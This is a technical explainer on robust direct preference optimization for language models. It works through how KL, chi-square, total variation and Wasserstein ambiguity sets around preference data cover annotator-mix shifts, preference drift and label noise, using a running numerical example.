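# Which real preference shifts KL and Wasserstein balls around preference data can represent

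## Preference data, its parts, and the idea of a worst case within a ball

After a language model's initial training, developers usually train it further on human judgements about which of two answers is better. These judgements come from particular people, prompts and a particular period, but the finished model later serves other people with other prompts. Distributionally robust preference optimization is a family of training methods meant to handle this difference. These methods train the model against the worst distribution of judgements within some distance of the collected ones. The distance is most often the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence or the Wasserstein distance, and the set of distributions within the chosen distance is called a ball.

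A ball protects only against changes that lie inside it. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, motivate their two methods with preferences that differ by region, demographic group and language, and shift with cultural trends. Whether such changes lie inside a KL or Wasserstein ball of usable size depends on which part of the data changes.

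### Comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

A preference comparison is one data point consisting of a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label $s$ that equals $+1$ if the annotator preferred $y_1$ and $-1$ if the annotator preferred $y_2$. The annotator may be a person or another model.

The standard statistical account of these choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each response a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

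$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

With rewards of 2 and 1, annotators choose the first response 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because only the difference counts.

The older way to use such data has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high reward, with a penalty for moving far from a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They solved the penalized problem for the reward and found that it equals a log-ratio of model probabilities plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is the DPO margin,

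$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes the average of the logistic loss $\ell = -\log\sigma(s\,m)$.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has made the first response 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model and the second a fifth as likely. The two ratios differ by a factor of 100, so the margin is $0.1 \times \log 100 = 0.46$. If the annotator preferred the first response, the loss is 0.49, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when the margin was zero. If the annotator preferred the second response, the loss is 0.95. Reversing a label changes the loss by exactly the size of the margin, so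 a reversal has the largest effect where the model is most confident.

When a share $p$ of annotators prefers the first response, the expected loss on that pair is $p\,\ell(+1) + (1-p)\,\ell(-1)$, which is lowest when the margin $m$ satisfies $\sigma(m) = p$. A flexible enough model therefore learns the average label. If $p = 0.9$, the best margin is $\log 9 \approx 2.20$.

### Three factors and a hidden annotator

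The distribution that generates comparisons splits into three factors:

$$P(x, y_1, y_2, s) = P(x)\; P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\; P(s \mid x, y_1, y_2).$$

The first factor is the distribution of prompts, the second is the distribution of response pairs given a prompt, and the third is the probability that each response wins. Xu and colleagues use this factorization and treat the two responses as independent draws from a single model, as do Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*.

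DPO datasets usually obscure the third factor. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, a robust method that handles the levels of shift separately, point out that standard training stores the preferred response first and sets every label to $+1$. The label is then constant, and a reversed judgement appears as two responses in swapped order. Both encodings hold the same information, but a distance between distributions can differ between them, because swapping two texts need not move the data as far as flipping a label. Reasoning is simpler when the order of the responses does not depend on which was preferred and the label varies.

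The factorization also leaves out the annotator. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a judgement but does not reach the learning algorithm, and annotator identity is one of their main cases. If annotators of type $z$ supply a share $\alpha_z$ of the labels, independently of the pair, then

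$$P(s \mid x, y_1, y_2) = \sum_z \alpha_z\, P_z(s \mid x, y_1, y_2).$$

Their example is a college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Suppose 80% of the students are high-income and all of them prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students, while all the low-income students prefer the grant information. The data then show the other content preferred 80% of the time, although each student always makes the same choice. An algorithm that sees only prompts, responses and labels cannot distinguish this population from one in which every student chooses the other content with 80% probability.

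Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the difficulty. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), aligning one policy to the average reward of a mixed population requires some information about the annotators. It may be enough to know when two comparisons came from the same person.

### A running example

The numerical examples use a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, each with a different response pair and one label. Annotators from group A supplied 90% of the labels and those from group B supplied 10%. Annotators were assigned to pairs at random, and the dataset does not record who labelled which pair. The two groups always prefer opposite responses on 30% of the pairs, the contested ones, and always agree on the rest. In deployment, the prompts and response pairs are the same, but half the users belong to group A and half to group B.

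| Kind of comparison | Expected number in the data | Share in training | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested pair, group A's choice wins | 2,700 | 27% | 15% |
| Contested pair, group B's choice wins | 300 | 3% | 15% |
| Pair on which the groups agree | 7,000 | 70% | 70% |

A model may recognize what group A likes on contested pairs but be unable to tell which of those pairs a group B annotator labelled. Plain DPO drives such a model's margin on contested pairs to 2.20 in favour of group A's choice. Its average loss on these pairs is then 0.33 under the training mix and 1.20 under the deployment mix. A model with a margin of zero on these pairs, meaning no learned preference, would have a deployment loss of 0.69, so DPO leaves the deployment population worse off on contested pairs than no training would.

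### Where the four shifts act

A change of annotators is a mixture shift, which changes the weights $\alpha_z$ but not each group's preferences. In the running example, it changes the share of labels for group A's choice on contested pairs from 0.9 to 0.5. Jian and Yang write the training distribution more generally, as a mixture of whole group distributions $P_g$, each with its own prompts and preferences. A new mix of people can then change all three factors at once, which is realistic because groups that disagree about answers often ask about different things.

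New prompts change the first factor. If contested topics grew from 30% to 60% of traffic while the annotators and their preferences stayed the same, that would be a pure prompt shift. New responses, such as those written by a newer model, change the second factor. Jian and Yang hold the second factor fixed because an offline dataset fixes its response pairs. This is a modelling decision about the training data, and it doesn't guarantee anything about the responses users will see.

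Drifting norms alter the third factor by changing the preferences $P_z$ themselves, while the mix of people stays constant. Drift can have the same effect on the labels as a change of annotators. If four ninths of group A switched to group B's preference on each contested pair, the label share would fall to 0.5, exactly as it does when the user base becomes half A and half B. A change of annotators can't reproduce drift on pairs where the groups used to agree, because no mixture of the old groups produces a disagreement there.

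Label noise differs in direction. The clean preferences are what users hold, and the training copy of the third factor is wrong from the start. Kim and colleagues model it by switching: if the true probability that a response wins is $q^*$ and a share $\epsilon$ of labels is reversed, the training data follow

$$q = (1-\epsilon)\,q^* + \epsilon\,(1-q^*).$$

If 10% of labels are switched, pairs on which everyone agrees show a 90% majority. The contested pairs in the running example have the same label frequencies, but there a real minority of 10% disagrees. A developer would want to discount the switched labels in the noisy case and give more weight to the minority labels in the contested one. Statisticians have studied corrupted samples for decades. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the term "distributional robustness" to that work, including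 Peter Huber's 1964 model, in which the observed data mix the true distribution with an arbitrary contaminating one.

### The worst case within a ball

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the expected loss under one distribution with the largest expected loss over a set of them:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)], \qquad \mathcal{U} = \{Q : D(Q, P_0) \le \rho\}.$$

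The set $\mathcal{U}$ is the ambiguity set, $P_0$ is the nominal distribution at its centre, and $\rho$ is its radius. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classifies robust DPO as a problem with two unknowns, the policy and the preference distribution, which move the loss in opposite directions. The distance $D$ determines which distributions count as near. A KL ball measures distance by how much the probabilities of outcomes change. A Wasserstein ball measures it by how far probability mass must move, using a ground cost between any two points, as described by Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*.

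The maximization provides robustness on the contested pairs by weakening the learned preference, which stays weaker even if the shift never occurs. Suppose the set contains every share for group A's choice between 0.7 and 0.9. While the margin favours group A, the worst member is 0.7, so the robust margin is $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ instead of 2.20. The loss in deployment falls from 1.20 to 0.78, but the loss under the training mix rises from 0.33 to 0.44. If the set reaches down to 0.5, the robust margin is zero and the loss is 0.69 under either mix.

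The ball can be centred on either of two distributions. One is the population that generated the data, in which a contested pair can receive either label, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The other is the empirical distribution, which puts equal weight on the 10,000 observed comparisons. It includes each pair only with the label that its one annotator gave, so the opposite label has probability zero, even though half of the deployment users would choose it on any contested pair. Xu and colleagues define their objective around the population and then substitute the empirical distribution. They prove that, for a simplified class of models, the solution from $n$ comparisons approaches the population's robust solution with an error of order $n^{-1/4}$. This result holds whether or not the deployment distribution lies in the ball.

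The choice of centre alone can determine whether a KL ball contains the true distribution. For continuous data, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, observe that a KL ball around the empirical distribution contains the true one with probability zero, whereas a suitably calibrated Wasserstein ball contains it with high confidence. Text is discrete, but there are so many possible prompts and responses that most deployment comparisons will never have occurred in training, so a KL ball around the empirical distribution has the same problem.

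The radius can be set to cover either sampling error or the shift between the data and deployment. Much of DRO theory sets it to cover sampling error, so it shrinks as data accumulate, and Kuhn and colleagues note that in the limit the problem becomes ordinary optimization under the true distribution. Here the true distribution is the one that generated the data, which may differ from the one in deployment. In the running example, group B's choice wins about 300 contested comparisons, and chance moves that number by about 17 in either direction. To match deployment, it would have to win 1,500. A radius fitted to sampling error is far too small to cover that difference, and collecting more data from the same annotators shrinks the radius without reducing the difference.

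### Three tests

For some preference shifts, a ball of finite radius contains the deployment distribution, and the required radius can be computed and compared with the radii in use. For other shifts, no finite radius is enough. The result depends on the distance, the centre and the encoding of the data, so a ball centred on the population can contain the deployment distribution at a finite radius even when no such ball centred on the dataset does.

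A ball large enough to contain the shift may also contain many distributions that nobody expects, so containment alone is a weak test. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn say a good ambiguity set should contain the true distribution but exclude pathological ones, which would force overly cautious decisions. Kim and colleagues apply the second requirement to preference data. They argue that a ball around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels includes distributions with heavy weight on very unlikely prompts or responses, so training works to reduce losses that hardly matter in use. They therefore keep the distribution of prompts and responses fixed and let only the labels vary, reasoning that uncertainty about prompts shrinks as data accumulate while uncertainty about human preference persists. This argument is strongest when the developer controls the prompts and weaker for a public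 product, where users write their own.

A shift can lie inside the theoretical ball without affecting either of the algorithms that Xu and colleagues run. The exact worst case is hard to compute for a language model, so both algorithms approximate it. The Wasserstein method adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the data point. The KL method gives more weight to observed comparisons with high loss, and its input is a temperature with no stated radius.

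For each pair, the label-only method of Kim and colleagues takes an estimate $q$ of the probability that the first response wins, and allows any $p$ with $(p-q)^2 \le \rho\,q(1-q)$. If $q$ is the population value of 0.9 on a contested pair, a radius of 1.78 is enough to reach the deployment value of 0.5. But the running example has only one label per pair, so $q$ is 0 or 1, the right-hand side is zero, and no other $p$ is allowed at any radius. As Kim and colleagues state, the method's loss then equals the plain DPO loss, unless the developer first softens the labels or collects several judgements for each pair.

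## What a KL ball contains

A KL ball of radius $\rho$ around a nominal distribution $P_0$ consists of every distribution $Q$ that satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_0) = \sum_z Q(z)\,\log\frac{Q(z)}{P_0(z)} \le \rho,$$

where $z$ runs over all possible comparisons, each with its prompt, two responses and label. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The formula uses only the two probabilities of each comparison and ignores the wording of the prompt and responses. Two comparisons that differ by a comma are therefore as separate as two on unrelated subjects.

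### No new comparisons

Every distribution $Q$ in a KL ball, whatever the radius, stays within the support of the centre $P_0$, meaning the comparisons to which $P_0$ gives positive probability. If $P_0(z) = 0$ and $Q(z) > 0$, the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite, and so is the divergence. $Q$ may drop a comparison that $P_0$ includes, because the corresponding term is then zero. This depends on the order of the two arguments. With $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0\,\|\,Q)$, the divergence could stay finite when $Q$ adds new comparisons, but would be infinite if $Q$ dropped an observed one. Xu and colleagues put $Q$ first, as is usual in robust training.

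A KL ball around a dataset of $n$ comparisons contains sets of weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ that sum to one, and the divergence of each set is $\sum_i w_i \log(n w_i)$. Dong summarizes this as KL ambiguity producing reweighting. The divergence reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when a single comparison has all the weight. For the 10,000 comparisons of the running example, that maximum is 9.21 nats. A ball of that radius contains every possible reweighting, so a larger radius adds nothing.

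In the running example, the ball contains distributions that put more weight on the 300 comparisons won by group B's choice, but none that put any probability on group B's choice in the other 2,700 contested pairs. The labels missing from the dataset have a total probability of 15% in deployment, so the deployment distribution is outside the ball at every radius.

The population that produced the data is outside the ball too. Even if the 10,000 pairs were the only ones that ever occurred, a second annotator would contradict the recorded label on 10% of the 2,700 pairs and on 90% of the 300. That is 540 expected contradictions, so the population puts 5.4% of its probability on labels that the dataset lacks, and any positive amount makes the divergence infinite.

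KL balls around data work as confidence sets when the list of possible outcomes is short and fixed. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) calculates the radius for $m$ outcomes from a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom, and the radius shrinks as the sample grows. With 20 outcomes and 10,000 observations, the 95% radius for KL is about 0.0015 nats. This calibration assumes that each outcome occurs many times, but almost every comparison in a preference dataset appears only once. A developer could sort comparisons into 20 categories and apply the calibration to each category's share of the data, but the resulting ball would cover changes in those shares only.

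### The price of a subset

Take any set of comparisons that has probability $p$ under $P_0$, and let $Q$ be $P_0$ restricted to that set. Inside the set, $Q$ is $P_0$ divided by $p$, so the log-ratio is $\log(1/p)$ at every comparison, and

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_0) = -\ln p.$$

No other distribution confined to the set is closer to $P_0$, because weighting the set unevenly only adds divergence. We can use this rule to convert a radius into a share of the data.

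| Radius (nats) | Smallest subset that can hold all the weight | In a dataset of 10,000 | Weight multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 9,900 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 9,048 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 6,065 | 1.65 |
| 1.0 | 36.8% | 3,679 | 2.72 |
| 2.3 | 10.0% | 1,003 | 10 |
| 4.6 | 1.0% | 101 | 99 |
| 9.21 | 0.01% | 1 | 10,000 |

A partial shift costs less. Raising a subset's share from $p$ to $q$, without changing the proportions inside or outside it, costs

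$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

In the running example, restricting the data to group B's 1,000 comparisons gives a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the full data. Restricting it to any other 1,000 gives the same divergence, whether they are the comparisons with the longest answers, those about cooking or those with mistaken labels. There are roughly $10^{1410}$ ways to choose 1,000 comparisons from 10,000, and a ball just large enough to contain group B's data contains all the resulting datasets.

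The ball also contains distributions more extreme than any user population could produce with the same prompts. By the formula for partial shifts, 2.30 nats can raise the 300 comparisons won by group B's choice from 3% of the weight to nearly 80%. If every user belonged to group B and the prompts stayed the same, such comparisons would make up only 30%. Training against this ball therefore prepares the model for a case where contested questions dominate the traffic and group A has disappeared.

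### The worst-case weights

Training needs the member of the ball with the highest expected loss. For any positive number $\tau$, called the temperature, define

$$Q_\tau(z) = \frac{P_0(z)\,e^{\ell(z)/\tau}}{Z_\tau}, \qquad Z_\tau = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big].$$

Taking the logarithm of $Q_\tau$ and averaging under an arbitrary $Q$ gives the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_0) + \tau\log Z_\tau - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q_\tau).$$

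If $Q$ is in the ball, the first term is at most $\tau\rho$. The last term is never positive and vanishes only when $Q = Q_\tau$. So no member of the ball has an expected loss above $\tau\rho + \tau\log Z_\tau$, and $Q_\tau$ reaches this limit if its own divergence from $P_0$ is exactly $\rho$. The worst-case weights are therefore proportional to the exponential of the loss divided by the temperature. The search over all distributions reduces to a search over one number, known as the dual problem:

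$$\max_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \inf_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau\rho + \tau\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]\Big\}.$$

In the worst case, the weight of observed comparison $i$ relative to comparison $j$ is $e^{(\ell_i-\ell_j)/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\tau$ is the temperature. The weights are nearly equal when the temperature is high, but the comparisons with the largest losses get almost all the weight when it is low. If a share $\kappa$ of the comparisons ties for the highest loss and the radius is at least $-\ln\kappa$, the temperature falls to zero and those comparisons get all the weight. Xu and colleagues set this case aside because $\kappa$ is normally so small that no reasonable radius reaches $-\ln\kappa$.

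### KLDPO fixes the temperature

KLDPO, the KL method of Xu and colleagues, applies the exponential weights to one batch of comparisons at a time. It computes the DPO loss of each comparison, subtracts the batch average, divides by $\tau$ and exponentiates. It then scales the weights to sum to one and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. Subtracting the average does not change the final weights when all comparisons share the same average and scaling. With several processors each holding a few examples, computing a separate average on each one made the weights noisy, so the implementation first collects the losses from all processors.

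In the exact solution, the constants are chosen so that the weights sum to one and their divergence equals $\rho$. KLDPO enforces only the first condition. The developer chooses the temperature $\tau$, and the implied radius is the divergence of the resulting weights. At the start of training, all losses are equal, so the weights are too, and the implied radius is zero at any temperature. As the model grows more confident, the losses spread out and the implied radius rises.

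The DPO coefficient $\beta$ also affects the implied radius. Reversing a label changes the loss by the margin, $\beta\log F$, where $F$ is the factor by which training has raised the odds of one response relative to the other. A comparison with the disfavoured label therefore gets $F^{\beta/\tau}$ times the weight of one with the favoured label. Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 in their LLaMA experiments and report temperatures $\tau$ from 0.005 to 0.1. With $\tau = 0.01$, one of the values they used for the 8-billion-parameter model, the weight ratio is $F$.

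Suppose that a model in the running example favours group A's choice on contested pairs and the agreed choice elsewhere, with the same $F$ on every pair. Only the 300 comparisons won by group B's choice then have a high loss. Applying the exponential weights to the whole dataset gives these values:

| Factor $F$ | Weight on the 300 comparisons | Implied radius (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start of training) | 3% | 0 |
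| 10 | 24% | 0.30 |
| 100 | 76% | 2.10 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 3.26 |

At $F = 100$, a temperature of 0.1 implies a radius of 0.004 nats, and a temperature of 0.005 implies a radius of 3.47 nats. One reported temperature therefore gives almost no robustness, while another puts nearly all the weight on 3% of the data. Real losses are less uniform than in this calculation, so a developer has to compute the divergence of the weights during training to know the radius.

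Reweighting within each batch limits the ball further. Xu and colleagues used batches of 64 for a small emotion task and 128 for the LLaMA models. In a batch of 128, the divergence can't exceed $\ln 128 = 4.85$ nats. Such a batch contains on average four of the comparisons won by group B's choice, and about one batch in fifty contains none, so it has no minority label to upweight. Weight also can't move between batches, so a batch with high losses counts as much as one with low losses.

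The opposite design fixes the radius, so the set stays the same size throughout training. In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) set the radius to 0.01 nats and solve the dual for a new temperature in every batch. They weight segments of generated answers during reinforcement learning rather than preference comparisons, but the calculation is the same. In the running example, a radius of 0.01 nats would let the 300 comparisons rise from 3% of the weight to at most 5.7%, however large their losses became. This design doesn't add missing labels, because the weights still apply only to what the batch contains.

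### A ball around the population

The population's support is much wider. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, both labels have positive probability on every pair, so changing the preference on any pair produces a finite KL divergence. This divergence has a simple bound when the distribution of prompts and response pairs stays the same.

Let $g$ be the reward gap between the two responses in the population, and $g'$ the gap after preferences change. The first response wins with probability $\sigma(g)$ before the change and $\sigma(g')$ after it. Writing $A(g) = \log(1+e^g)$, whose derivative is $\sigma(g)$, the divergence between the two label distributions is

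$$A(g) - A(g') - \sigma(g')\,(g-g').$$

This is the error of a straight-line approximation to $A$, drawn at $g'$ and evaluated at $g$. By Taylor's theorem it equals $\tfrac12 A''(\xi)(g-g')^2$ for some $\xi$ between the two gaps. The second derivative is $\sigma(\xi)\sigma(-\xi)$, the same curvature that Xu and colleagues compute for the DPO loss, and it never exceeds $1/4$. The total divergence is the average over prompts and response pairs, so if no reward gap moves by more than $d$,

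$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_0) \le \frac{d^2}{8}.$$

Moderate-sized KL balls therefore easily contain mild changes. A shift of $d = 0.5$ moves an evenly split pair to 62–38, and the KL divergence is at most 0.031 nats even if every pair shifts by that much. A shift of $d = 1$ moves an evenly split pair to 73–27, with a bound of 0.125 nats and an exact divergence of 0.111. The bound is loose for lopsided pairs. Increasing a gap from 4 to 5 raises the winning probability from 98.2% to 99.3%, but the divergence is only 0.005 nats. If only a share $s$ of the pairs changes, the bound falls to $s\,d^2/8$.

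Large reversals require a much larger radius. Turning 90–10 into 10–90 on every pair requires 1.76 nats, and a ball of that radius also contains the data restricted to any 17% subset. If all annotators agree on a pair, as they do on 70% of the pairs in the running example, the Bradley-Terry gap would have to be infinite. A distribution with new disagreement on such a pair is outside even the population ball.

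The population ball describes the theoretical objective. Two conditions limit what Xu and colleagues prove about reaching that objective from data. One is that the response pairs must vary in all the features the model uses under every distribution in the ball. By the $-\ln p$ rule, a ball of radius 2.3 nats contains the population restricted to any tenth of itself, so every tenth must meet this condition on its own. A large enough ball includes distributions made up entirely of comparisons that test a single feature, so the assumption fails.

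Their error bound also contains a factor $e^{L/\underline{\lambda}}$, where $L$ is the largest possible loss and $\underline{\lambda}$ is the lowest temperature in the dual. To keep the bound constant, the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to this factor. With a loss of 0.69 and a temperature of 0.005, the lowest in their experiments, the factor is about $e^{138}$, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice at that setting.

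### Chi-square and total variation balls

KL is one of a family of distances, the $\phi$-divergences, that average a convex function $\phi$ of the ratio $Q/P_0$. They differ in how much they increase when $Q$ gives probability to outcomes that $P_0$ excludes. Under the convention in *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities*, placing probability $x$ on such an outcome adds $x$ times the limit of $\phi(t)/t$ as $t$ grows. For KL, $\phi(t)/t$ is $\log t$, which has no finite limit. Kuhn and colleagues classify all $\phi$-divergences by whether this limit is finite.

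The chi-square divergence averages $(Q/P_0 - 1)^2$ under $P_0$. Its growth rate is also infinite, so $Q$ must stay within the support of $P_0$. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition. Restricting the data to a share $p$ gives a chi-square divergence of $1/p - 1$. For a tenth of the data this is 9, while the KL divergence is 2.30, so a radius chosen for one divergence can't be reused for the other.

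The chi-square weights rise linearly with the loss instead of exponentially. Jin and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is at most the mean loss plus $\sqrt{\rho}$ times its standard deviation, with equality as long as no weight would become negative. At their chi-square radius of 0.1, the 300 comparisons in the running example could rise from 3% to 8.4% of the total weight. Kim and colleagues' label-only set is a chi-square ball applied to the two labels of one pair.

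Total variation distance has a finite growth rate. It equals half the sum of $|Q(z) - P_0(z)|$, which is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving probability to a new comparison adds no more to the distance than moving it to one already in the dataset. On the 10,000 pairs of the running example, the deployment distribution is at a total variation distance of exactly 0.15 from the dataset, although no KL ball around the dataset contains it. Every KL ball does lie inside a total variation ball, since any distribution within $\rho$ nats of the dataset is also within $\sqrt{\rho/2}$ of it in total variation.

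A total variation ball of radius 0.15 also contains every distribution that moves 15% of the probability to any other comparisons. The exact worst case takes that 15% from the comparisons with the lowest losses and puts it all on the one possible comparison where the model's loss is greatest, which might be a meaningless prompt with a label that contradicts an extremely confident model. If all the deployment prompts are new, the deployment distribution is at the maximum distance of 1 from the dataset, and a ball of that radius contains every distribution.

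The algorithms that use total variation don't search this larger set. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) deals mainly with changed prompts and defines its objective over a total variation ball around the training distribution. But its algorithm only reweights the examples in each batch, using the weights that give the highest loss within total variation $\rho$ of equal weights, so it doesn't consider unseen prompts or missing labels. With a batch of 64 and $\rho = 0.1$, the weight on the highest-loss example rises from 1.6% to 11.6%, and the weights on the six lowest-loss examples fall to zero.

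Mandal and colleagues wanted their method to require only small changes to existing training code, and reweighting a batch does. An algorithm that covered the rest of the ball would have to construct comparisons that are not in the dataset. Total variation can't be used to choose among them, because moving a given amount of probability from a training prompt to a close paraphrase changes the distance as much as moving it to a string of random characters.

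## What a Wasserstein ball contains

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other by moving probability. The cost depends on how far the probability travels, so a close paraphrase is nearer than a random string. If $d(z,z')$ is a distance between two comparisons, the Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is

$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

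Here $\pi$ is a transport plan, which specifies how much probability moves from each comparison $z$ to each comparison $z'$. The amounts leaving each $z$ must add up to its probability under $P$, and the amounts arriving at each $z'$ must add up to its probability under $Q$. The ground cost is $d(z,z')^p$, and the ball of radius $\rho$ contains every $Q$ with $W_p(Q,P_0) \le \rho$.

Suppose a dataset has two comparisons, one about cooking and one about tax, each with weight 0.5. In deployment, a reworded version of the cooking question appears with weight 0.2. The reworded question is at distance 0.1 from the original cooking question and 0.95 from the tax question, and the two original questions are at distance 1 from each other.

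| Source of the new question's weight | KL divergence | Total variation | Wasserstein, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cooking question | infinite | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| The tax question | infinite | 0.2 | 0.19 |

In the second case, the optimal plan moves 0.2 directly from the tax question to the new one, with a transport cost of $0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.19$. Moving 0.2 from tax to cooking and another 0.2 from cooking to the new question gives the same result but has a transport cost of 0.22.

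### The worst case moves comparisons

Training needs the largest expected loss in the ball. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the dual formula, which again reduces the search over distributions to a search over one number:

$$\max_{W_p(Q,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho^p + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_0}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big(\ell(z') - \gamma\, d(z,z')^p\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

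The multiplier $\gamma$ is a penalty per unit of transport, and each comparison moves to wherever the loss minus the penalty for the move is greatest. For any $\gamma$, no distribution in the ball can have an expected loss above the right-hand side, because its plan uses at most $\rho^p$ of transport and no move gains more than the supremum after the penalty. The $\gamma$ that minimizes the right-hand side makes the two sides equal. The Wasserstein worst case changes the content of the observed comparisons but keeps their weights, whereas the KL worst case only reweights them.

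A Wasserstein ball of any positive radius therefore includes distributions with prompts, responses and labels that are not in the dataset, as long as the ground cost of reaching them is finite. In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues present this as a way to anticipate "black swans", damaging events absent from the sample, which a KL ball around the sample excludes.

The radius limits how much probability can go to a distant comparison, but it doesn't exclude the comparison. With order 1 and a radius of 0.01, every comparison can move by 0.01, or 1% of them can move by 1. A meaningless prompt at distance 2 from the data can receive at most 0.5% of the probability. Order 2 restricts long moves more, so the same prompt can receive at most 0.0025%. A ball of order 2 lies inside the ball of order 1 with the same radius.

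These figures can't be interpreted without choosing a distance $d$. Zhu and colleagues say that developers use the ground cost to specify which things count as similar, and they list a badly specified ground cost among the choices that can make such methods fail. The definition that Xu and colleagues use works with any metric on comparisons, so it doesn't by itself determine the distance between a preference and its reverse.

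### The price of reversing a label

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, set this price explicitly. For examples with features $x$ and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, they define

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \|x-x'\| + \tfrac{k}{2}\,|y-y'|.$$

Reversing a label changes $|y-y'|$ from 0 to 2, so the label term $k|y-y'|/2$ rises from 0 to $k$, the label-flip cost. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) omits the division by two, so its label-flip cost is $2k$ for the same $k$.

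If $Q$ differs from $P_0$ only in having a share $f$ of its labels reversed, one transport plan is to flip exactly those labels. The distance is therefore at most $kf$ with order 1 and at most $k\sqrt{f}$ with order 2. In the running example, labels missing from the dataset make up 15% of the deployment distribution, so 15% of the weight must flip. The ball around the dataset therefore contains the deployment distribution at a radius of $0.15k$ with order 1, or $0.39k$ with order 2.

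The ball also contains every other way of flipping 15% of the labels, and the worst case may flip quite different labels from the real shift. Flips raise the loss most on the pairs with the largest margins. Suppose the margin is 2.20 on contested pairs and 4 on agreed pairs, and only labels can move. The order-1 worst case then flips 1,500 labels on agreed pairs and raises the average loss by 0.60. The real shift would raise it by 0.26, all of it on contested pairs.

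Exact robust training against this ball lowers the largest margins until flipping any kind of pair would raise the loss equally. If the model has one margin for contested pairs and one for agreed pairs, both end up at 1.52. The worst case then places 1,260 of its 1,500 flips on agreed pairs and 240 on contested ones. The model still gives group A's choice an 82% probability on contested pairs. Its deployment loss there is 0.96, better than the 1.20 of plain DPO but worse than the 0.69 of a model with no preference. It also loses confidence on the pairs where everyone agrees. The ball contains the deployment distribution, but training against it mostly protects against flips on agreed pairs, which nobody expects.

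Jian and Yang prevent flips from concentrating in this way by giving each pair its own ball. Their flip cost is 1, so a radius of $\rho$ lets at most a share $\rho$ of the label probability on each pair reverse. When the margin is positive, the worst-case loss on a pair is the ordinary DPO loss plus $\rho$ times the margin. This loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ if $\rho$ is below one half, and at zero otherwise. At $\rho = 0.05$, the best margin is 2.94. But the radius must be 0.5 to contain the running example's deployment distribution, because half of the label probability on each contested pair reverses. If the same radius applies to every pair, the best margin is zero everywhere and the model learns nothing.

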